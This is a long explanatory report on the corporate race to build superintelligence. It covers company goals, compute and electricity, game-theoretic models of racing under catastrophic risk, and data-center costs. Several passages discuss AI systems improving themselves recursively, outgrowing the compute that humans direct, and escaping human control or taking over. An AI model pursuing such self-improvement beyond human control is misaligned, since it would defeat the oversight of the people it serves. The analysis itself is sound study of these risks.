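# The corporate race to build superintelligence, its energy and infrastructure needs, and the options of smaller countries

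## The companies, what they say they are building, and the terms used

A small group of technology companies, most of them American, is spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips, buildings and electricity for artificial intelligence (AI). Several say their goal is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The companies compete for customers, researchers, chips and, increasingly, electricity. Countries that cannot spend on the same scale have to decide whether to build large models anyway, supply the companies that do, or specialize in something narrower.

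*Trump Made Big Tech's 'Super Intelligence' Pitch Official* (James McCallef, Novaknown, 2026) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 1998 defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches people across all mental tasks, so superintelligence would exceed AGI. There is no agreed test for either. As of October 2026, none of the companies claimed to have built a superintelligence, though some executives use the word loosely enough to include a good personal assistant.

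President Trump's executive order of September 29, 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), requires US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for AI in general. According to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), the term covers everything US law already defines as artificial intelligence. This report uses "superintelligence" in its narrower sense, which excludes the spam filters and route planners that the federal term includes.

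### Compute, and two units of electricity

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's computers process enormous amounts of text, images and code, adjusting the weights slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. Training a leading model uses tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. If the company publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with enough hardware can run it.

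Running a model is separate from training it. The weights stay fixed, and the computer uses them to work out a reply. One reply takes little computing power, but the total grows with the number of users, and it grows faster when people give long tasks to AI agents that work unattended for hours. In October 2026 Meta told investors that its Muse model was "very compute-intensive to run" and that it expected to improve the cost efficiency more than tenfold within a year. A new data center may therefore be meant as much for running the current model as for training the next one.

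Compute is the processing capacity that both jobs need. It comes mostly from accelerators, chips that perform huge numbers of simple multiplications at once, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). These chips use so much electricity that the industry now measures its largest sites by power rather than by floor area or number of machines.

A gigawatt (GW) is a unit of power, the rate of energy use. It equals one billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is an amount of energy. Power relates to energy as speed does to distance. Drawing one gigawatt for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 TWh, and a data center with a 1 GW connection that draws 70 percent of it on average uses about 6.1 TWh a year. Companies announce sites in gigawatts while national statistics count electricity in terawatt-hours, so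 anyone comparing the two has to assume what share of its capacity a site will use on average. An announced site uses no electricity until it has been built, filled with chips and connected.

### Who takes part, and who depends on whom

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta are the four American companies that build data centers on the largest scale, and they are called hyperscalers. The first three rent much of their capacity to customers, while Meta builds mainly for its own services. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers, companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, and they rent most of their compute. Google and Meta are both hyperscalers and frontier developers. Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, also combines the two roles, on a smaller scale.

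| Company | Stated goal | Main models | Source of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | "Personal superintelligence" for everyone | Muse | Own data centers, plus leased sites |
| Microsoft | "Humanist superintelligence" | MAI; its Copilot products also use OpenAI's models | Own data centers, plus capacity from other operators |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | AGI, and its use in science | Gemini | Own data centers, largely with its own TPUs |
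| Amazon | Growth of its cloud business, AWS | Nova | Own data centers, with its own and Nvidia's chips |
| OpenAI | AGI that benefits all of humanity | GPT, the basis of ChatGPT | Mostly rented, from Microsoft, Oracle and others |
| Anthropic | A safe transition through transformative AI | Claude | Mostly rented, from Amazon, Google and others |
| xAI | Understanding the universe | Grok | Own data centers around Memphis, with Nvidia chips |
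| Alibaba | Artificial superintelligence | Qwen | Own cloud in China |
| DeepSeek and Moonshot | AGI | DeepSeek, Kimi | Own clusters and Chinese cloud providers |

Some of the companies in this table also invest in their rivals and supply them with computing. Google has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, as heise's *Google DeepMind CEO* notes, and rents it computers, so when a customer switches from Gemini to Claude, Google loses a subscription but sells some computing. Amazon is also an investor in Anthropic and a supplier to it. Microsoft's ties to OpenAI went further, since according to Fortune (2025) their contract barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the size of the models it could train. A new agreement in late 2025 allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI independently, and it set up a superintelligence team within weeks.

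Even the hyperscalers run short of computing capacity. In *Follow the CAPEX*, a running tally of their capital expenditure, Fitzgerald (2026) reported that Microsoft had lowered its spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity it had arranged to use. Nearly everyone buys chips from Nvidia. Google depends on Nvidia least because it has its own chip, the TPU. It now sells TPU systems to other companies, so it is Nvidia's competitor as well as its customer.

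US export controls limit the Chinese developers' access to the best accelerators. Alibaba is a large cloud provider, while DeepSeek and Moonshot are much smaller. Although they are well behind the leaders, all three have released advanced open-weight models at low prices. According to eNCA's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026), this has led American companies to cut prices and build cheaper models of their own.

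The current race began as a competition over products. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, prompting what Semafor later called "a kind of existential reckoning". In 2023 Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine, Google rushed out a chatbot and merged its two AI laboratories into Google DeepMind, Anthropic launched Claude, and Musk founded xAI. By 2025 the talk had moved on from chatbots to superintelligence. That January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was turning toward "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", and DeepSeek startled investors with a cheap and capable open-weight model. In July, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta promised "personal superintelligence that empowers everyone" in an essay reprinted by VentureBeat, and Microsoft's superintelligence team followed in November. Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google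 through an innovator’s dilemma* recounts how Google meanwhile recovered so well that OpenAI declared a "code red". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a September 2026 White House document about the era of "Super Intelligence" that bears the signatures of Trump and leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia.

### What the companies mean by superintelligence

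Zuckerberg set out his case at length in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of August 10, 2026. He expects people to be using superintelligence "in the next few years" and thinks the important question is who will have it. He argues that because people's values conflict, no single system could be benevolent to everyone, so safety has to come from competition among many systems, each directed by a different person or business. In his example, a litigant can win a case he deserves to lose if only he has a superintelligent lawyer, but if both sides have one, the case is decided on its merits. He uses this argument to support Meta's plan to offer billions of people a personal agent, free or cheap, along with some open-weight models. The agent he says he already uses monitors his sleep and plans baking recipes for him and his daughter, which is far less than Bostrom's definition of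 superintelligence requires.

The lawyer analogy suits contests in which each side can respond to the other, so it fits less well where a single attack, such as the release of an engineered pathogen, can do its damage before anyone responds. Zuckerberg asks for "additional humility" on biology. He proposes controls on physical materials and faster approval of treatments, and would change course if harmful cases began to appear.

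Zuckerberg's own discussion of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, raises a bigger difficulty. He writes that any developer that refuses to give such a system substantial compute will fall behind, and that a system working on its own efficiency could in theory get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. His remedy is for Meta and like-minded companies to build so much compute that people can direct the large majority of it. But in the case he describes, a majority of the hardware would not be enough. If a self-improving system held 10 percent of the world's compute and used it 100 times as efficiently as everyone else, it would have about eleven times the effective capacity of the other 90 percent. The remedy works only if efficiency gains spread quickly. Zuckerberg says competitors copy innovations within months, but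 he also calls a lead of just two months "incredibly valuable". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, sounds less confident. Giella quotes him as finding it "hard to imagine a world where humanity can maintain control" over fully unconstrained self-improvement.

Meta has a commercial interest in the conclusion too. It is trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, which mostly keep their weights private, and eNCA points out that flexible rules for open models would give Meta an advantage over both.

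OpenAI's leaders make much the same argument about power. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) favored a future in which people hold superintelligence in a decentralized way over one in which a handful of companies control it. He gave the same belief in shared prosperity as the reason for "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small". Both OpenAI's and Meta's arguments are somewhat strained, because the companies propose to prevent a concentration of power by concentrating very large amounts of computing in private hands.

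OpenAI has been less consistent about timing and vocabulary. In a post for the company's tenth anniversary, in December 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "almost certain to build superintelligence" within the next ten years. The plan that Altman and Pachocki (2026) published the following June, *Built for broad benefit*, does not use the word. Its goals are an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. Altman and Pachocki expect that AI systems may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. An automated AI researcher is close to what Zuckerberg means by self-improvement, so the plan still includes the most direct route to superintelligence.

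Microsoft uses the term "superintelligence" for something narrower than its usual meaning. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) starts from the usual definitions, with AGI as the point where a machine matches people at all tasks and superintelligence as going far beyond it. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, says he instead wants systems for particular domains, with limits on their autonomy, which he thinks will be easier to control. His best example is a diagnostic system that solved 85 percent of the difficult case challenges in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where by his account human doctors reach about 20 percent at most. That performance is superhuman in one field, but it does not meet Bostrom's standard for superintelligence. Suleyman also rejects talk of a race to AGI, although he later describes "immense competitive pressure" and worries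 that less safe systems could develop faster than safer ones.

Google DeepMind's stated aim has barely changed since 2010, when its co-founder Demis Hassabis pitched investors a two-step plan to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. He recalls that people were confused (McDowell, 2026). Hassabis usually speaks of AGI, and his definition is demanding: a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain. In an essay quoted in TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*, he wrote that AGI was "only a few short years away". He places superintelligence beyond AGI, and his examples, reported by heise, are a mind that takes in weather satellite data directly or thinks in 14 dimensions.

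Anthropic describes its mission as helping the world pass safely through the arrival of transformative AI. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred the term "powerful AI", by which he meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and running in millions of copies. Although his term is plainer, such a system is closer to Bostrom's superintelligence than Suleyman's diagnostic system is. In September 2025, Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, named artificial superintelligence as the long-term aim.

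Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence on the October 2026 earnings calls of the two largest spenders, Amazon and Alphabet. A month earlier, the signature of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had appeared on the White House document. Amazon's executives said demand for cloud services was driving their spending, because customers who invest in AI also buy more ordinary computing and storage. The executives believe AWS can grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. Alphabet's executives attributed most of their spending to technical infrastructure for AI, and also mentioned the cost of inventory for TPU sales.

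A word count from two calls is weak evidence of motive. Shareholders want to know when the money will come back, and Hassabis, whose laboratory is part of Alphabet, had told a Google audience in May that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity". Nobody can tell from the accounts how much of the spending is for superintelligence and how much is for cloud customers, because the same accelerators can serve a customer this month and train a Gemini model the next. Still, both companies can justify spending this much without promising superintelligence, and they would probably keep building for some time even if their directors stopped believing in it.

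## Why the companies race

Demand from cloud customers largely explains why Amazon and Alphabet keep building. It explains less about Meta, which builds mainly for its own services and chose an enormous expansion at the end of 2025, before Mark Zuckerberg had seen the models it was for. In an interview published on October 12 (Cheeky Pint, 2026, *Muse Wonder*), Zuckerberg put the cost at "$100 billion, $200 billion" and recalled asking his chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, "are you sure this is going to work?" He gave the figure offhand, but *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) compares it with Meta's forecast of $130 billion to $145 billion in capital expenditure for 2026, nearly double the $72.2 billion in 2025.

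### What a company gains by being early

Some of the gain is commercial. A company with a better model attracts customers, whose money helps pay for the next model. Meta also has a defensive motive. Wallace (2026), in *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple’s terms*, suggests that Zuckerberg's wish to own everything from chips to data centers dates from the smartphone years, when Meta's apps ran on systems that Apple and Google controlled. In 2021 Apple began letting iPhone users block apps from tracking them, and Meta later put the cost at about $10 billion for 2022 alone. After that experience, Meta would have reason to avoid renting its AI from a competitor even if it did not expect superintelligence.

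The prize gets larger if AI takes over AI research, because a small lead could then widen instead of closing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies the race using a scenario in which AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. The first half of that distance takes about 15 months, so a rival three months behind on the same path would be only halfway there when the leader finished.

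Those durations are assumptions, and researchers disagree about how soon anything of the kind will happen. In November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought two of them together to discuss the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AIs more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil put it at around 20 percent and Daniel Kokotajlo above 50 percent (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Patel himself expects superintelligence by 2030. He still grants the skeptics that current models lack learning abilities that people use at work, and that this limits the models' productivity (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). But even Erdil's 20 percent is a large chance for a company deciding how much to build.

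Companies also have to commit early, ordering chips, sites and power connections before they know how good their next models will be. Wang said that Meta commits such sums "long before there's proof points", which he called "the opposite of Lean Startup", a school of management that advises founders to test ideas cheaply first. Meta planned for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana to grow to five gigawatts. Zuckerberg thinks that enough compute could reach AGI by brute force, according to *扎克伯格谈Muse*, 龙's Chinese account of an interview Zuckerberg gave in September. A company that waits for proof has to queue behind those that ordered earlier. Even Microsoft cannot always get the capacity it has arranged to use, as the cut in its spending forecast showed. Ordering early also keeps capacity away from rivals, whether or not the buyer intends that.

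It is then easy to believe that buying too few machines costs more than buying too many. InternetUA's *Ставка у $100 млрд* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the Cheeky Pint interview, gives Zuckerberg's reasons. He thinks technology follows a power law, in which only the size of the eventual win matters. If the new models had failed, Meta could also have used the machines to improve the recommendation systems of its social networks, which already earn it hundreds of billions of dollars.

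The second reason matters more than it may seem to. Suppose a company thinks there is a one-in-five chance that extra capacity will prove decisive, and expects to waste $100 billion if it does not. Buying then makes sense only if going without would cost the company more than $400 billion in the decisive case. If the company can put half of the capacity to another use, that threshold falls to $200 billion. Hyperscalers can therefore take this risk more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic, because their large existing businesses give them many more uses for spare capacity.

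Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, was less relaxed than Zuckerberg. Wang, whom Witman quotes, said Li took him aside many times at an executive gathering in Hawaii to warn that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Investors have also reacted nervously to each increase in Meta's spending. Another weakness of the argument for overspending is that it sets no limit. It supports spending $200 billion about as well as $100 billion, and each company that acts on it raises the amount the others think they need.

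### Does the winner take all?

The case for racing depends on how much of its advantage the first company can keep. Meta's recent history suggests that a company can be late and recover. Its Llama 4 models met a lukewarm reception in April 2025, and Zuckerberg rebuilt the team around Wang. On October 12, 2026, Meta released Muse Wonder, the first model from Wang's laboratory that the company calls frontier-class. Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, also counts Meta among the leaders. The laboratory has fewer than 200 people, according to InternetUA. Meta's Muse app was late too, appearing almost four years after ChatGPT, but the delay did little harm at first. The app went to the top of Apple's chart of free apps and passed 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks. Google had made a similar recovery before Meta.

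In the August essay Meta published, Zuckerberg measures leads in months. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, also trail the leaders by some months. One possible reason they stay so close is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness*, Lambert (2026) and Jean-Stanislas Denain of the research group Epoch AI discuss, among other questions, how much distillation helps explain the size of the gap. Both admit they are very uncertain about where AI is heading.

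In the October interview, Zuckerberg and Wang argued that AI will not be winner-take-all. InternetUA reports their reasons without saying which man gave which. In 2023 many people feared that one laboratory would improve its own AI recursively and take over the world, but this has not happened. Distillation transfers what the largest systems have learned to small, cheap ones that many developers can use. The companies also have different goals, since most focus on automating office work while Meta is building an assistant for private life. No team keeps up a perfect pace, so rivals gain ground whenever the leader stalls.

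This describes the market so far fairly well, but it is weaker as a forecast because all of the catching up happened while people still led most of the research. If the leader's AI were doing the research, the leader might not stall. The leader could also withhold its model from followers that depend on distillation. Catching up has also been expensive. Meta did it while doubling its capital expenditure, so its example gives little reason for optimism to a company or country that cannot do the same. In 2026, the gains seem to go to a handful of very rich companies, and being first among them seems to give only a temporary advantage.

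If innovations spread within months, as Zuckerberg holds, each company loses less by being a little late and has less reason to hurry. Meta could justify its spending as necessary to remain one of the winners, but this would not require it to reach superintelligence first.

### When safety costs speed

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call races a risk amplifier because they push developers to release systems before testing them adequately. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a small mathematical model of such a race. In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its skill minus its safety, and the fastest team wins. The probability that the winner's AI works safely equals the safety level the team chose;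 otherwise, everyone suffers a disaster.

Suppose, for example, that two teams know each other's skill. Each values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and the other team's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. The more skilled team leads by an amount d and chooses a safety level s, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Its rival can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, for an expected payoff of about s − d. Staying behind gives the rival s(1 − e). The rival stays behind only if s is no larger than d/e, so d/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. With a lead of 0.05 and the same enmity, the chance is 90 percent.

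Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger tends to rise with the number of teams and the enmity between them. They also found that it grows as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. If two teams know they are equally capable, either can win outright by cutting safety slightly, so they undercut each other until no safety remains. A team that does not know where it stands gets only a slightly better chance of winning from the same cut, while the risk still definitely increases.

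The effect is reversed for a team that knows it is far ahead, because once d exceeds e, the leader can choose complete safety. So whether publishing capabilities makes a race safer depends on whether the published figures show a close race. The model is also very simple. Each team chooses a single level of safety once, and no customer prefers the safer product.

### How much faster than a common rule

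Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to estimate how much competition speeds up AI development. His model has three frontier developers, which he calls labs. Each lab uses a fixed 5 percent of its compute for safety research and divides the rest between serving customers and capability research, choosing the split once for the whole period. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a business of some value, and one also wins commercial leadership, a prize worth half of the industry's total value.

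A lab that arrives early is more likely to win the prize, but not certain to. A one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if all three were level. This is far from winner-take-all and closer to what happened between Meta and its competitors.

Two forces make the labs go faster than they would if they agreed on a speed. The contest effect is the advantage a lab gains over its rivals by reaching superintelligence earlier. That advantage is worth nothing to the industry as a whole, because some lab wins the prize at any speed. The hazard externality is the danger that a lab's speed adds for the others, which the lab ignores. Each of the three labs bears only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds.

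Gan compares the two forces by calculating how much a one-month delay must reduce the risk of catastrophe before a lab will accept it. He measures this risk by cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole period. Labs acting together would accept the delay if it reduced the hazard by 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for receiving their profits a month later. A racing lab would require 8.3 points: 0.25 for the same delay in profits, 0.5 because of the hazard externality and 7.5 because of the contest. In general, a racing lab requires a reduction of Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the strength of the contest (0.075) and π the prize's share of the industry's value.

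The model also needs a link between research and time. Compute doubles every six months, and the pace of research grows with the square root of the compute behind it, so research capacity doubles every year. At the full-speed share of 50 percent, a lab finishes in 18 months. For any other share x, in percent, the finishing time T in months follows from

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

The last bracket equals 1.83. If a lab halves its research share to 25 percent, the square root is 1.41, the right-hand side is 3.59, and T is 22.1 months. The delay is only about four months because the slower lab does more of its work later, when it has more compute.

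| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing (assumed) | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Contest half as strong | 8% | 29.4 | 49% |
| Contest twice as strong | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
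| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

Gan assumed the 75 percent chance of catastrophe, taking it and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing labs put half of their compute into capability research, then chose the strength of the contest that made them do so. This limits what the model can show about causes, because the losses from waiting and the hazard externality could explain little of the assumed speed, so the contest had to explain the rest. Gan calculated how strong a contest would have to be to produce such a race, but nobody has measured whether the real one is that strong.

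The share of the risk attributed to the contest also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. If the hazard externality is removed first, the contest accounts for 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger gives triple weight, relative to that danger, to everything it gains from speed, including the prize.

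The 69-month figure calls for caution because the model assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months whatever the labs do with it, an assumption Gan lists among his limitations. Over 69 months compute grows roughly 2,900-fold, so 0.06 percent of it at the end is more than three times what a racing lab uses for research at the start. Companies that had almost stopped capability research might not keep paying for that growth, or find enough electricity for it. The 30-month case, which caps the delay, is easier to imagine, and it still leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

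Slowing down helps only because safety research accumulates in the meantime. A year of this research is assumed to cut the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only lengthen the exposure to dangerous systems, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. The estimate of 69 months therefore depends on safety research making this much progress before the most capable systems exist.

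Gan also runs the model with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule then lowers the chance to 3.8 percent and the research share to 0.72 percent, so by the formula above the labs finish in about 48 months. Racing labs still go much faster than they would by agreement, but on average the hazard externality now accounts for more of the gap than the contest does. The contest's share is 69 percent if it is counted first, 20 percent if it is counted second and 44 percent on average.

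If the probability is below about 11.8 percent, no contest strength in the model reproduces the assumed 50 percent research share, because the losses from waiting and the hazard externality alone would push labs past it. Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10 percent, which is under that limit, but Gan's probability should be higher because it is for a takeoff at full speed.

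The fit also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because the same danger is then concentrated in fewer months and a lab avoids more exposure by hurrying. This is a practical problem, since the AI Futures Project's own median forecasts for this stretch range from 9 to 18 months. The fit fails too if the chance of catastrophe is above about 49 percent even after a year's pause, or if more than about 79 percent of the hazard comes from having capable systems in use rather than from training new ones. The labs still race in the short takeoffs. If Gan keeps the contest at its original strength and shortens the takeoff to 9 or 12 months, they put the maximum of 95 percent into research.

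One lab can do little by slowing down alone. If it drops to the common rule's 0.06 percent, its rivals slow only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a reduction just over a quarter as large as the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. The benefit of more safety work is also partly offset because labs respond by racing harder. When every lab spends 25 percent of its compute on safety, they race at 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is still 53.6 percent. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for audits but sets no limit on speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

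Full openness would work better in the model. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and each would feel the full effect of its research on the shared danger. They would then choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. This result might encourage Zuckerberg, but Meta is far less open than Gan's ideal requires. A company that releases some of its models after a delay keeps its head start until then, and foreign rivals can read whatever it publishes.

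Gan's model leaves out revenue, the omission that matters most for the hyperscalers. In the model, a lab gains nothing from serving customers along the way, so danger is the only reason to hold compute back from research. Amazon and Alphabet say that customers are the main reason they build. This revenue could draw compute away from research, or it could pay for more compute for both, and the model does not determine which.

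### Preemption when everyone shares the disaster

In Gan's model, the danger slows the labs somewhat. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the more extreme conclusion that a larger catastrophe does not deter either side. The model, by the finance scholar David Tan, dates from December 2025 and has two players, meant chiefly to represent the United States and China. Each can deploy an AGI now or let the other do it.

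Let V be the value of a working AGI, I the cost of deploying it, p the probability that it is safe, and D the loss from a catastrophe. The player who comes second gets a share S of the value. The leader expects (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I, and the follower expects SpV − (1 − p)D. The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it drops out when a player compares leading with following. If the follower gets none of the value, a player prefers to lead whenever V exceeds I/p.

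Suppose, with invented numbers, that deployment costs 1, a catastrophe costs each player 10, and the AGI has a 50 percent chance of being safe. Each player then wants to deploy first once V passes 2, although deployment yields an expected profit only when V is above 12. Tan calls the range between 2 and 12 the "suicide region". If the two players decided jointly and counted both their losses, they would wait until V reached 22. Raising the cost of catastrophe to 100 lifts the profit threshold to 102 but leaves the racing threshold at 2.

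The result depends heavily on the assumption that the second player gets nothing. If the players split the value equally, neither would ever deploy merely to be first. In the numerical example, a follower's share of about 45 percent would make the players as patient as a joint decision-maker. But with a share of 25 percent, each player would deploy first at a value of 4, even though a profit would require a value of 16. The commercial race seems far from winner-take-all, since Meta could arrive late and still find millions of users. Tan has military and political dominance in mind, where the loser may keep much less.

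Tan also assumes that the players are equally likely to cause a catastrophe. If each instead believes it is the more careful one, the size of the catastrophe matters again, and a larger one gives each more reason to lead. With the numbers above, a player that thinks its own AGI is 50 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 40 percent prefers to lead whenever V is above zero, rather than only when V is above 2. Tan sees this reasoning in Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, each of whom has justified moving fast partly by pointing to who might otherwise build AGI first.

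Zuckerberg said in September that competition and liability already give AI companies enough reason to build safely, as CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026) reports. Liability does help in Tan's model, because it falls on the leader alone and so does not cancel out. But to bring a private decision into line with the joint one, the penalty would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe, which is more than any company or government could pay. The penalty would also have to take effect before the harm, for example through a deposit that a developer forfeits by deploying without a safety certificate. Ordinary liability pays out after the harm, so it only covers accidents after which a court still exists and the company can still pay.

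The most questionable assumption is that Tan's player compares deploying now only with a rival deploying now, and never with both waiting. Waiting together would have some value, because in the same model the chance of a safe AGI rises with time spent on safety research. Tan argues that the race is already under way and that each side must expect the other to continue. He contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who consider the players before the race begins and find that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from a catastrophe would exceed what the first mover stands to gain.

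Whether a player expects its rival to wait depends on what it can see of the rival's work. Tan thinks monitoring would calm both sides while neither was close to deployment, but would set off a sprint once the one behind saw that the other was about to finish. Such a sprint is consistent with the work of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh lean toward the opposite view in another 2026 model. According to Gan's summary of it, a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder to maintain.

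## What a gigawatt of AI capacity costs and how it is paid for

Epoch AI, which tracks the largest sites through satellite images and permits, estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. About $30 billion of that buys IT hardware, which the buyer expects to replace in about six years. The other $14 billion pays for the building, cooling and electrical equipment, construction labor and land.

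Other estimates run from $25 billion to $60 billion, partly because they describe different machines. The research firm Bernstein estimated $35 billion in late 2025, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), while Nvidia was telling investors $50 billion to $60 billion. Bernstein thought Nvidia's figure was based on later, more expensive chips. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) gives $25 billion to $30 billion, but that estimate dates from September 2025 and leaves out custom accelerators. Estimates also differ in what they count as a gigawatt. Epoch AI counts only the power that reaches the servers, whereas a site with a one-gigawatt connection must also run its cooling from that gigawatt, so it holds fewer chips and costs less.

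### What the money buys

Nvidia sells its Vera Rubin generation in racks, cabinets that hold 72 accelerators each. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that Foxconn, which assembles such machines, expects a one-gigawatt Vera Rubin site to cost up to $47 billion. The site would hold up to 3,557 racks at roughly $9.1 million each, or about $32.4 billion in total. That leaves about $14.6 billion for the rest of the site, very close to Epoch AI's figure.

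Morgan Stanley puts the price of a rack lower, at $7.8 million. According to Tom's Hardware, the bank estimates that each accelerator costs $55,000 and that memory accounts for about a quarter of the rack's cost. Combining these estimates with Foxconn's figure for the number of racks gives a rough cost breakdown for one gigawatt.

| Part of the site | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | $14.1 billion | 33% |
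| Memory | $6.9 billion | 16% |
| Rest of the rack: processors, networking, circuit boards, cooling, power supplies | $6.7 billion | 16% |
| Outside the racks: building, cooling plant, power equipment, land and other items | $14.6 billion | 35% |
| Total | $42.4 billion | 100% |

The last part is what remains of Foxconn's total after subtracting the racks, and it may include some of the networking between them. The split between accelerator and memory costs is also uncertain, because each accelerator comes with its own fast memory. If Morgan Stanley's one-quarter figure includes that memory, the two amounts overlap and the rest of the rack costs more than the table shows.

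In a separate model, Epoch AI estimates that a hyperscaler pays $8.5 billion a year to own and run one gigawatt of Nvidia's older GB200 servers. The model spreads each purchase over its working life and adds a return on the capital, so $10 billion of servers and network equipment costs $2.4 billion a year, and $10 billion of buildings costs $1.3 billion a year.

Electricity is a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI estimates it at about $590 million a year, or 7 percent of the total, assuming that the servers draw 71 percent of their maximum power on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14 percent, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Foxconn's estimate is higher, at $1.3 billion, but that is still only a sixth of the value it expects the hardware to lose each year.

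These proportions are why companies will pay well above the usual price to get power sooner. At Epoch AI's rates, $30 billion of IT hardware costs $7.2 billion a year, or $600 million a month. If finished servers sit idle for a month without a grid connection, their owner loses about as much as a year of electricity would cost.

### Packaging and memory

Even a company with the money may have to wait for accelerators, because capacity is short in both packaging and memory production. Packaging joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), closely enough for data to move quickly between them. Zafar, in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*, describes the supply of this memory as a further constraint. Bernstein expects the newest kind, HBM4, to triple in price to $53 per gigabyte in 2027, and Nvidia to pass the increase on to its customers. According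 to FactSet (2026), the HBM shortage is also raising the price of the ordinary memory in storage and networking equipment.

Rising prices make spending a poor guide to how many machines companies are adding. TrendForce, which forecasts the electronics market, expects shipments of Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks to grow by more than 50 percent in 2027, and their total value to grow by 214 percent to more than $710 billion. If both forecasts are right, the average rack will cost about twice as much as in 2026. Racks cost more partly because they perform better, since a Vera Rubin rack does more computing than the one it replaces. But they also cost more because they are scarce, so a company that doubles its budget may not get twice the capacity.

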